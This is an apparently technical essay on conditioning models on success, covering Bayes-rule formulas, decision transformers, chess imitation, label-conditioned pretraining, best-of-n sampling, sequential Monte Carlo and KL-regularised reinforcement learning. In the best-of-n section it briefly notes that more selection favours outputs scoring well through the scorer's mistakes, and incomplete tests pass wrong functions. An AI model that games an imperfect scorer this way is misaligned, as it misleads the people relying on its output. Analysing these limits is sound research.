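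In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They also planted wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers. They scored each turn only on whether the model added the new number correctly, so an old mistake didn't count against later turns.

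Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record was correct, but they too got worse with planted errors. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may lead models to pursue success rather than likely continuations. Another possible reason is that these models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first.

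The whole list was in the input, so the models had all the information they needed. The planted errors were evidence only about how careful the answerer was, which makes the result closer to the example of the weak card player than to that of the stock trader. The models may also have just copied a pattern, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests whether a model that reliably solves a problem still does so after giving wrong answers in earlier turns. On spatial reasoning problems, reliability carried over poorly for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy with two earlier errors barely correlated with its accuracy without them (0.13). It carried over much better for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

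A model could avoid delusions more easily if it could tell its own words from others'. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for this ability by measuring how uncertain models were about the next token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was less uncertain when continuing its own replies than when continuing other models' replies to the same prompts. The base model, trained only to predict text, showed no such difference. In OLMo-3, the difference appeared after supervised training on assistant replies and grew with reinforcement learning.

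A model that recognises its own text may still treat it as evidence. In chat format, Llama's uncertainty fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as the model had predicted. The model may have grown more confident because of its own guess, or it may have been carrying out a plan it had already settled on. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and they did not test agents whose own words alternate with search results or files.

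A language model can also learn a false link between text and success from its training data. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, point out that people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. A model trained to resemble highly rated text would learn this link from their ratings. Assigning texts to readers at random breaks the link in the training labels, because readers no longer choose what they rate, but it doesn't stop the model from treating its own later words as evidence.

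The direct evidence for predictor-policy incoherence still comes from toy games. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this incoherence might help explain why language models need careful prompting, and they propose testing full-scale language models next. One test would be to have a model start several difficult proofs, ask it to predict whether it will complete each one, and compare its predictions with how often it does.

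## How far above its data can conditioning lift a model?

The gain from conditioning on success depends on how much the recorded actions differ in quality. Conditioning hardly changes the policy if they all succeed about equally often, but if they differ a lot and outcomes don't depend on luck, exact conditioning can turn a policy that succeeds once in a thousand episodes into one that always succeeds. Trained networks usually fall well short of this. Their actions often don't depend on the requested return, and they have difficulty combining parts of different episodes. Even without conditioning, a predictor can average out the individual mistakes of the players it learned from and outperform every one of them.

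### An exact formula for the gain

Russo works out the gain for episodes that end in success or failure. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of success after action a in state s, if the data policy makes all the later choices. Let V(s) be the data policy's probability of success from state s, which is the average of Q over the actions it takes there. Bayes' rule then gives the success-conditioned policy:

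π₊(a | s) = P(a and success | s) / P(success | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

This is the commuter formula applied at every step. Since Q can't exceed 1, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V(s). From a state where the data policy succeeds half the time, conditioning can at most double the probability of an action.

Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state. The first is the relative improvement, which is the increase in the chance of success, divided by V(s), when the agent draws one action from π₊ and then returns to the data policy. The second is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved and is the average of (π₊/π₀ − 1)² over the data policy's actions. The third, which Russo calls action-influence, is the variance of Q over the data policy's actions, divided by V(s)².

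The proof starts by rearranging the formula for π₊ as π₊/π₀ − 1 = (Q − V)/V. Squaring both sides and averaging under the data policy gives the χ² divergence on the left and action-influence on the right. An action drawn from π₊ succeeds with probability E[Q²]/V, where E is also an average under the data policy. Subtracting V and dividing by V gives the relative improvement, (E[Q²] − V²)/V². This is the variance of Q divided by V², so it also equals action-influence.

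The commuter example confirms this:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | (0.718 − 0.66) / 0.66 | 0.088 |
| χ² divergence | 0.6 × (0.455/0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.545/0.4 − 1)² | 0.088 |
| Action-influence | (0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24²) / 0.66² | 0.088 |

For the two slot machine arms with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, action-influence is only 0.0001. Conditioning therefore raises the success rate by a ten-thousandth of its starting value, which closes 1% of the gap to the better arm.

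Gains from conditioning can compound over successive steps. In a version of the card game where a player wins only by choosing ten diamonds in a row, a random player wins once in 1,024 games. At each card, choosing a diamond doubles the player's chance of winning, so action-influence is 1 and conditioning also doubles the chance. Over ten cards, the chance rises from 1/1,024 to 1.

Russo also proves that following π₊ for the rest of the episode improves the chance of success by at least the action-influence at the current state. Exact conditioning therefore never makes the policy worse. This guarantee requires the recorded state to include everything the data policy relied on, so it doesn't apply to the newcomer who has no radio. It also holds only for the definition of success used to select the episodes.

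Developers can use the identity to estimate the gain before they deploy a model, without running any new episodes. At each state in the successful records, they can compute the χ² divergence between the action probabilities of the original and conditioned models, then add up the divergences along each record. The average of these totals is, to a first approximation, the relative improvement.

A trained network only approximates π₊, and Russo bounds how much this error can change the success rate. For text generation, if the network's total prediction loss on a successful answer averages Δ nats more than the best possible loss, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 nats could change the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The bound is looser when the environment involves chance. Russo ran no large-scale experiments and leaves open how well the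 χ² estimate works in real training.

### Why rare actions stay rare

Trust-region methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a policy while limiting how far each update can move it. Russo shows that conditioning on success does the same thing automatically. Among all policies within a certain χ² divergence of π₀, π₊ has the largest improvement, as estimated at the states the data policy visits. The divergence is summed over the states that successful episodes visit, and its limit is the action-influence summed over those same states.

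This is because the estimated improvement comes from multiplying the change in each action's probability by that action's advantage (how much better than average it is) and averaging the results. For a given total amount of change, this average is largest when the changes are proportional to the advantages, as they are in the formula for π₊.

Most other trust-region methods measure movement with KL divergence. The χ² divergence penalises a policy much more for favouring actions that the data policy rarely took. If the data policy takes an action with probability δ, the highest probability a new policy can give it under a fixed χ² limit shrinks in proportion to √δ. Under a KL limit of the kind that allows a policy to drop old actions, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ). With both limits set to 1, and KL measured in nats, the highest probabilities are:

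| Probability under the data policy | Highest under the χ² limit | Highest under the KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

Russo describes conditioning as conservative for this reason. Conditioning never moves the policy without a matching improvement in success, but action-influence limits how far the policy can move, and that limit can be very large. Suppose the data policy takes an action once in a million tries, and no other action ever succeeds. Action-influence is then about a million, and conditioning raises the action's probability from one in a million to 1.

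### Setting a higher bar

When returns are numbers, someone has to decide what counts as success. Like Toussaint and Storkey, Russo keeps the original objective by setting the probability of success equal to the return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem then applies directly to the average return.

Developers often keep only the episodes whose return exceeds a threshold. Russo studies the effect of this filtering with a slot machine that has 100 arms, which the data policy pulls equally often. One arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts are rarely far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1.

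The table below works through a slightly simplified version, in which the 99 ordinary arms all have the same distribution (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5):

| What counts as success | Probability of the special arm | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 0.010 | 0.504 |
| Success with probability equal to the payout | 0.018 | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.8 | 0.030 | 0.512 |
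| Payout above 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the special arm exceeds it 92% of the time and an ordinary arm only 30% of the time. At 0.99, the special arm passes only 1.5% of the time, against 6.4% for an ordinary arm, because its payouts are rarely that extreme. Conditioning then favours the more volatile ordinary arms and does worse than the data policy.

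Russo expresses this trade-off as an exact ratio:

gain with the threshold / gain with the original objective = √(action-influence with the threshold / original action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between how good each action is under the original objective and how good it looks under the threshold. Raising the threshold can separate the actions more sharply, which increases the first factor, but raising it too far lowers the correlation and eventually makes it negative. In this example, even the best threshold closes only about 2% of the gap between the data policy and the special arm, because the data policy rarely pulls that arm.

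### Learning several goals at once

Russo's guarantee seems to conflict with an earlier result by Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. They study agents that practise many goals and relabel each episode with the goal it actually reached, as upside-down reinforcement learning does with returns. They prove that this can make the agent worse, and that each repetition can make it worse still.

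Suppose a robot practises throwing a ball into a left bin and a right bin. Throw A lands in the left bin 60% of the time and in the right bin 40%, and throw B does the reverse. When asked for the left bin, the robot already uses throw A 90% of the time, so it succeeds 58% of the time. It is equally good at hitting the right bin and practises aiming for each bin equally often.

Relabelling pools all the throws, half of which are throw A. Of the balls that landed in the left bin, 60% came from throw A, so the retrained robot uses throw A 60% of the time when asked for the left bin. Its success rate falls from 58% to 52%.

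Eysenbach and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the procedure into two steps. Pooling averages the robot's policies for different goals, which can make performance worse, and conditioning then improves on that average. This is compatible with Russo's theorem because Russo compares π₊ with the policy that produced all the data. In this example that is the pooled policy, which succeeds 50% of the time, and conditioning improves on it. Eysenbach and colleagues instead compare the new policy with the robot's previous policy for the same goal. The two baselines are the same if the robot practises only one goal.

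Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second network to predict actions without the goal as input. Dividing the goal-conditioned probability by this network's probability removes the effect of pooling. For the left bin, the ratios are 0.6/0.5 for throw A and 0.4/0.5 for throw B. Multiplying the robot's old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 by these ratios and renormalising raises the probability of throw A to 0.93.

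The correction matters most when practice is unbalanced. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, it improved the median result by only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the data in those tasks, the median improvement was 149% for skewed actions and 62% for skewed goals. Pooling also does little harm when different goals take the agent through different states. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the standard tasks may have made earlier methods look better than they are, because the data in those tasks were close to uniform.

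### Asking for more than the data contain

Exact conditioning is undefined when the requested return never occurred, because Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A network still outputs an action, but it depends on how the network extrapolates, and none of the guarantees apply.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, tested this on the Hopper and Walker robot tasks. They removed the highest-scoring episodes from the training data, then requested returns below and above the best that remained. The decision transformer achieved the requested returns only where the data contained many similar ones. It was unreliable in sparsely covered ranges and above the remaining maximum.

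Their own method, Doctor, checks its actions against learned values. At each step it samples many returns near the requested one, predicts an action for each, and estimates the return each action would lead to. It then takes the action whose estimate is closest to the requested return. If the request is impossibly high, this is the action with the highest estimate.

Doctor kept following requests somewhat beyond the best return in its data. On datasets from mediocre policies, its value check reduced the average gap between requested and obtained returns from 28.6 to 12.0 for Walker, and from 12.9 to 10.4 for Hopper. The agent could still overshoot low requests. When Pei and colleagues requested returns of 10, 40 and 80 in a maze task, it obtained 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

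*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proves that as the requested return grows, the policy of a related method, Q-Align DT, approaches the one that always takes the action with the highest learned value. The proof assumes that the data cover every action. In both methods, learned values make extreme requests safer, so the ability to exceed the best recorded return comes from estimating values and not from conditioning alone.

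### Joining the good halves of different episodes

A dataset can contain every step of an excellent plan even if no single episode contains them all. Combining pieces of separate episodes is called stitching, and return conditioning is poor at it.

Suppose a park has an east gate and a west gate. Some hikers from the east gate take a forest path and score 4 for enjoyment. The rest walk to a hut and turn back, scoring 2. Hikers from the west gate all walk to the hut and continue to the summit. They score 10, and they earn all of those points after the hut. A newcomer at the east gate could score 10 by walking to the hut and continuing to the summit.

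Conditioning doesn't find this plan, because no recorded hiker from the east gate scored more than 4. A request for 4 leads to the forest path, and a request for 10 falls outside the data for that gate, even though scores of 10 appear elsewhere. A method that learns values would find the plan by first learning that the hut can lead to 10, then crediting that value to the walk there from the east gate. Return conditioning credits the same walk with 2, because that is what the hikers who took it scored.

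Memory can add to the problem. A network that is given only the hiker's current location may continue the route from the hut to the summit. But if it is given the whole walk, an accurate prediction is that a hiker from the east gate will turn back, because every such hiker did. A network may still generalise across the two groups. In Chen and colleagues' shortest-path experiment, some of the decision transformer's paths combined pieces of several random walks.

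The decision transformer does much worse on larger tasks. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reports that the decision transformer scored 65.6 in the simplest small maze but only 4.3 and 1.2 in two medium-sized ones. IQL, a value-based method, scored 87.5, 71.2 and 70. The robot is rarely rewarded in these mazes, so the scores don't measure stitching alone. Pei and colleagues used Maze2D, a benchmark that tests stitching more directly. The return-conditioned transformers without learned values did badly there, while Doctor outperformed even the value-based methods overall.

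### Why a network may ignore the requested return

A return-conditioned network is supposed to achieve the score requested, even a mediocre one. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tests this on each of the nine D4RL robot datasets, with requested returns ranging from the lowest to the highest on the benchmark's scale and 30 episodes per request. The error below is the root mean square gap between requested and obtained scores. QT and QCS are transformers trained to favour actions with high learned values.

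| Method | Average error in following requests | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT and QCS earn high scores but match the requested return less closely than the decision transformer, because they favour high-value actions regardless of the request. A high maximum score is therefore no evidence that a network uses its return input. On HalfCheetah, the decision transformer's behaviour hardly changed with the requested return.

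A medical simulation gave a similar result. Pei and colleagues asked for either 40% or 80% of the highest return in the data, intending the higher request to produce more aggressive treatment. The decision transformer barely responded. Doctor obtained higher returns with the higher request, but also more adverse events.

One explanation, suggested by Russo's identity, is that a model may ignore the requested return and still predict actions almost accurately. In an episode with hundreds of steps, a single action often has little effect on the total return, so action-influence is small at each step and the correct action probabilities are nearly the same for a high return as for a low one. The network would have to learn many of these tiny differences for their effects to add up, and ordinary training errors could hide the differences.

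This can't be the whole explanation, because better training makes networks more responsive on the same data. Q-Align DT estimates the value of the network's chosen action, changes the requested return slightly, and estimates again. The training objective adds a penalty if a higher request leads to a lower-value action or a lower request leads to a higher-value one. On the HalfCheetah dataset from a mediocre policy, this and the method's other changes reduced the error from 29.2 to 12.4. Removing a small convolution layer, which mixes information from neighbouring steps, raised the average error on the datasets from mediocre policies from 9.2 to 14.2 but barely affected the best scores.

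The usual input format may be another cause. A decision transformer receives the return-to-go from every recent step, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that it needs only the latest one under standard assumptions. Successive values differ only by a reward the agent has already received, which adds nothing useful if the observations and actions already contain all the relevant information about the past.

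Wang and colleagues remove the returns from the sequence. Their network processes the observations and actions, then uses the latest return-to-go to rescale and shift the features from which it predicts the next action. Across the nine robot datasets, this change raised scores by about 10% on average. Nearly half of the total gain came from one Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. On the corresponding HalfCheetah dataset, the score rose only from 42.5 to 43.0.

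Hiding the older returns from the original network barely changed the scores, so redundancy alone doesn't explain the improvement. How the return enters the network seems to matter more. But Wang and colleagues measured only the reward the agent obtained, and as QT and QCS show, a higher score doesn't establish that a network follows requests more closely.

### How a predictor can beat all of its teachers

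The limits so far concern conditioning, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that a predictor can also outperform everyone in its training data without being conditioned on success. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, and gave each model only games by players below a certain rating.

The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves with the probabilities it predicts, while near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. This temperature doesn't involve reward, unlike the one in control as inference.

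| Highest-rated player in the training data | Model's approximate rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | No improvement over the best player |

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of position, and each of three players understands a different one. Every position has four possible moves, one of them best. Each player finds the best move in the kind they understand and guesses in the other two, so each is right half the time.

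A perfect predictor of this group gives the best move a probability of 0.5 in every position and each of the other three moves about 0.17. It is also right half the time if it samples from those probabilities, but always right if it plays the most probable move, because the expert in each position plays the best move while the other players spread their guesses over all four moves.

The paper proves that a low temperature is necessary in its setting, where the model learns perfectly and every player contributes equally to every position. At temperature 1, the model's average reward is the average of the players' rewards, which can't exceed the best player's.

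In the chess games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 helped most in a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

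Voting also requires the players to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500 than in those of the weaker groups, and they suggest this is why the model trained on that group's games didn't improve. The comparison covers only positions that occur often enough to measure, mostly openings and endgames. They add that their results show that a model can remove errors, but give no evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

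If most people make the same mistake, a majority vote repeats it. In the original commuter example, a vote among all commuters picks the highway, the worse road, while a vote among the punctual ones picks the back road.

Russo's guarantee no longer applies when the two methods are combined, because it covers drawing actions from π₊, not always taking the most probable one. If only 20% of past commuters used the back road, most of the punctual ones still took the highway, so the highway wins a vote among them. Drawing from π₊ would raise the on-time rate from 58% to 62%, but always following the vote would lower it to 50%.

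## How are language models conditioned on success?

Developers condition language models on success in four main ways. They can write a prompt that implies a good answer, label good answers during training, score the model's answers with an outside program, or train the model further towards high-scoring answers. Developers use all four for much the same purpose, to shift the model's own distribution of answers towards the successful ones. The methods differ in what has to be accurate for them to work, and in whether the extra effort goes into training or into each answer.

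Suppose a user asks a small language model for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Success means that the function is right for every list. The median of a list of even length is the average of its two middle values, which programmers sometimes forget. Left to itself, the model writes four kinds of function:

| Function | Probability | Right for odd lengths | Right for even lengths |
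|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list and finds the median step by step | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Calls Python's ready-made median function | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Forgets to average the two middle values | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| Other errors | 0.72 | No | No |

Exact conditioning on success leaves only the two correct kinds, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The success rate is 0.2, so the optimization pressure is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.3 bits (1.6 nats).

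In practice, someone has to check for success, and the check may be incomplete. If the tests use only lists of odd length, 28% of the model's functions pass, but only 20% are correct. Exact conditioning on passing those tests therefore gives a correct function only 0.20/0.28, or 71%, of the time.

### A prompt that implies a good answer

The method that takes the least compute is to put a claim of success in the prompt, such as the comment "passes all tests" above a function. A model trained to predict text continues with the kind of code that usually follows such a comment. The method needs no further training or scorer, and each answer takes the same compute as it would without the claim.

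It works only as well as the claim separates good code from bad in the training text. Suppose that 30% of programmers who wrote a correct function added the comment, and so did 20% of those who wrote a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a correct function given the comment is:

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.27

The comment therefore raises the success rate from 20% to only 27%. If the two percentages were swapped, because careless programmers boast more, the comment would lower the rate to 14%. For the rate to reach 90%, the comment would have to be 36 times as common above correct functions as above wrong ones.

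The surrounding text is also evidence of the quality of what comes next. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, note that a model given low-quality code tends to continue with more of the same, even when the user wants something better. If a user pastes in a messy file and asks for a median function, the file may weaken the effect of the comment.

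Models trained as assistants may hardly respond to prompts that state how good their answer will be. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the assistant model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mathematics problems along with the feedback its answer would supposedly receive. The model solved 76.2% of the problems when the feedback was praise and 77.4% when it was a complaint that the answer was incoherent. Luo and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the model's training, which used only verified good answers. The result covers one model and one set of problems, and it doesn't show how a model trained only to predict text would respond.

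### A label learned in training

Developers can make the claim more reliable by adding it to the training data. For the median function, they would test each function in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. A user then starts the prompt with the "good" marker. If the tests are complete and the model learns perfectly, this gives π₊. If the tests contain only lists of odd length, the marker means only that a function handles odd lengths, and the success rate rises no higher than 71%.

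Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied this to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with a marker before every sentence or line. In the main experiment, a classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion). The average toxicity score of the model's generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers. The same classifier determined the markers and the final scores, so the comparison can't reveal toxic text that the classifier misses.

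Korbak and colleagues found that deleting the bad text instead of marking it also reduced toxicity but made the model worse at predicting text in general. The markers let a model learn from bad text without producing it.

Their experiment with Python code shows why the choice of label matters. The label measured how closely each line followed a style guide, and the model learned to write tidier code. But it did worse than a model trained in the ordinary way on a benchmark that runs the code and tests the results. The label didn't measure whether the code was correct, which usually matters more to a user who asks for a median function.

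Adding the markers earlier in pretraining also helped. In a test on leaking personal information, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 when the markers were present throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they were added halfway, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. But the protection was far from complete. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would cause bad output, the scores kept getting worse and had not levelled off by the end.

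The main extra work is scoring the whole training set, although the scorer can be much smaller than the model. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the data.

#### Ranks, comparisons and written criticism

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, add labels to a model that has already been pretrained. Their method repeats three steps:

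1. Sample answers from the current model and score them.
2. Sort all the answers so far by score, divide them into five equal groups, and give each group its own marker.
3. Train the model to produce each answer given its marker, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The next round samples with the top marker.

The top marker means "in the best fifth so far", not "correct". The two coincide in the first round of the median example because exactly a fifth of the first answers are correct. If only a tenth were correct, half of the functions with the top marker in that round would be wrong.

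Lu and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. Quark reduced this to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark's text also stayed closer to ordinary English. Human judges who compared the two methods on these prompts found no difference in toxicity but rated Quark's text as more fluent.

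In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023), each training example contains a bad answer and a good answer to the same question, both labelled. For our prompt, a function that forgets to average the middle values might come first, followed by one that remembers. The model can learn from the difference between them, and when it is used, the prompt ends with the label "Good". Because paired answers are often similar, a model could do well in training just by copying the first one, so Liu and colleagues hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens. Human judges preferred this model's summaries 45% of the time and those of a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback 31% of the time, with the rest ties. They also preferred its summaries, by 42% to 30%, to those of a model trained with a single label per answer.

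A label can also be a whole written review. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano criticise a model's answers, then trained the model to produce each answer given its criticism. With o for the answer, x for the question and c for the criticism, the ideal result is:

P(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

Bayes' rule applies here too, with "a reviewer would write c" as the condition. The trained model solved 68.5% of a set of mathematics problems when the prompt contained an entirely positive review and 17.1% when it contained an entirely negative one. Before this training, the model solved 63.8%.

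The model clearly learned what the reviews mean, but asking for a bad answer changed its accuracy ten times as much as asking for a good one. Exact conditioning on a correct answer would give 100% accuracy on every problem the model ever solves. A network can't do this because it has to choose its first words before anyone can review the answer. It also can only write correct answers that it can work out, whereas making a mistake on purpose is much easier. After further rounds of training on its own newly reviewed answers, the model averaged 38.7% across five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as the 38.4% for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

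*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained this way may also learn to follow incorrect criticism. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) removes the need for criticism when the model is used. Its model writes a draft, receives criticism and writes a second version, and training on both versions teaches it to do better without the criticism.

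#### Labels for robots

Robot developers now use the same method with models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds. They use it to calculate the advantage of each recorded action and add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. As with other learned values, a bad action gets less credit for a lucky ending than it would if whole episodes were labelled. On the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Part of the gain came from new practice data and human corrections.

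Amin and colleagues also describe a way to strengthen a label's effect after training. The program multiplies each action's original probability by the ratio π(action | positive) / π(action), raised to a power β. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger β favours positive actions more strongly.

Whether this helps depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose tests on our median functions pass every correct function but also pass each wrong one 10% of the time at random. Ordinary conditioning then gives a 71% success rate, and β = 2 raises it to 96%. But if the tests instead always pass the functions that omit the averaging step, the rate stays at 71% however large β is, because those functions get the same labels as the correct ones. Amin and colleagues mostly kept β at 1 because high values can push a robot towards extreme movements. They instead raised the advantage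 needed for a positive label.

They label every human correction as positive, which assumes that the experts always correct the robot well. The threshold for other actions is a matter of judgement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline for a group of 96 robots, labels the top 30% of moments as positive. *ALIGN* (2026) observes that better robot models still leave open how to treat stretches of mixed quality.

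### A scorer at generation time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers as it produces them. Rejection sampling draws functions until one passes the tests, then returns that one. Its answers follow π₊ exactly, with no approximation by a network. It needs an average of 1/P(S) attempts, where P(S) is the success rate, so the median function takes five attempts and a task with a one-in-a-million success rate takes a million.

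Best-of-n sampling draws a fixed number of answers, n, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It also works with numerical scores, where there may be no clear point to stop sampling.

#### How far best-of-n moves the model

A well-known formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n. We can derive it by giving each answer a rank u, the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. If no two answers tie, the rank of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

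KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that many researchers were wrong to treat this as an exact value. It is an upper bound, and it is close to the truth only when every individual answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to repeat one. With a yes/no score, it can be far too high. These are the figures for the median function with complete tests:

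| n | Chance of a correct function | Actual KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.62 |

After about 20 draws, at least one function nearly always passes, and all the passing functions tie. The divergence then stays at 1.61 nats, the same as for exact conditioning, however many more functions are drawn. With the careless tests, the chance of a correct function also stops rising at 71%. With a numerical score, the selection doesn't level off in this way, so more draws keep favoring outputs with higher scores, including those that score well because of the scorer's mistakes.

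*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version of best-of-n sampling that picks one of the n answers at random, weighting each by exp(score / temperature). As n grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the exponentially tilted distribution, and the divergence between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. If a correct median function scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the temperature is 0.2, the paper bounds the divergence at 0.32 nats for 10 draws and 0.04 for 100.

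#### Scoring unfinished answers

Best-of-n uses as much computation on unpromising answers as on good ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed controlling language models with sequential Monte Carlo, which compares answers while they are still incomplete. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the algorithm extends every draft, gives each one a weight, then resamples so that drafts with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

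When only the finished answer has a score, weighting the drafts requires an estimate of how each will turn out. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network, called a twist function, to make this estimate. For a yes/no score, the ideal twist is the probability that the original model would finish the draft successfully, which is the same as a backward message in control as inference.

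Suppose 30 of 100 drafts of the median function begin by sorting the list, and such drafts end up correct half the time. The other 70 begin differently, and about 7% of such drafts end up correct because they call the ready-made function. The overall success rate is 20%, so a sorting draft gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and any other draft gets 0.07/0.2, or about 0.36. After resampling, there are about 75 sorting drafts and 25 others, the same proportions as among correct functions. If the model finished these drafts without further resampling, about 39% would be correct. Repeating the cycle after every line raises the share of correct drafts further.

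An error in the twist does less damage than an error in the final score. Zhao and colleagues use the true score for the last weighting, so a poor twist wastes computation but doesn't change the target distribution, and the method still approaches the right answer with enough drafts. If the final score is inaccurate, the method approaches the wrong target, and better twists only speed this up.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that the ideal twist is intractable, since it averages over every possible continuation. *LatticeSMC* (2026) explains that all the drafts in a set answer the same prompt, so any part of a learned twist's estimate that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the weights. A twist may predict success well across many prompts because it has learned that median functions are easier than sorting algorithms, yet still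 be useless for choosing between two median functions. The twist helps only if the drafts already differ in ways that affect the result.

The method therefore requires training the twist and generating many parallel drafts for each answer. Repeated copying can also leave the drafts nearly all alike. *Sampling for Quality* counters this by proposing random changes to drafts and accepting them with a probability that preserves the target distribution.

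### Training towards the tilted distribution

Methods that use a scorer at generation time require extra computation for every answer. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead, changing the model so that a single sample is likely to score well. The usual objective for language models is the average reward minus α times the KL divergence from the original model, π₀. As shown earlier, the tilted distribution π₀ × exp(reward / α) / Z maximizes this objective.

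Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the training. The original model is the prior, the reward is evidence, and training searches for a model close to the posterior. Best-of-n and rejection sampling are other ways of reaching such a posterior. If a correct median function earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the target depends on the temperature α as follows:

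| Temperature | Chance of a correct function | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

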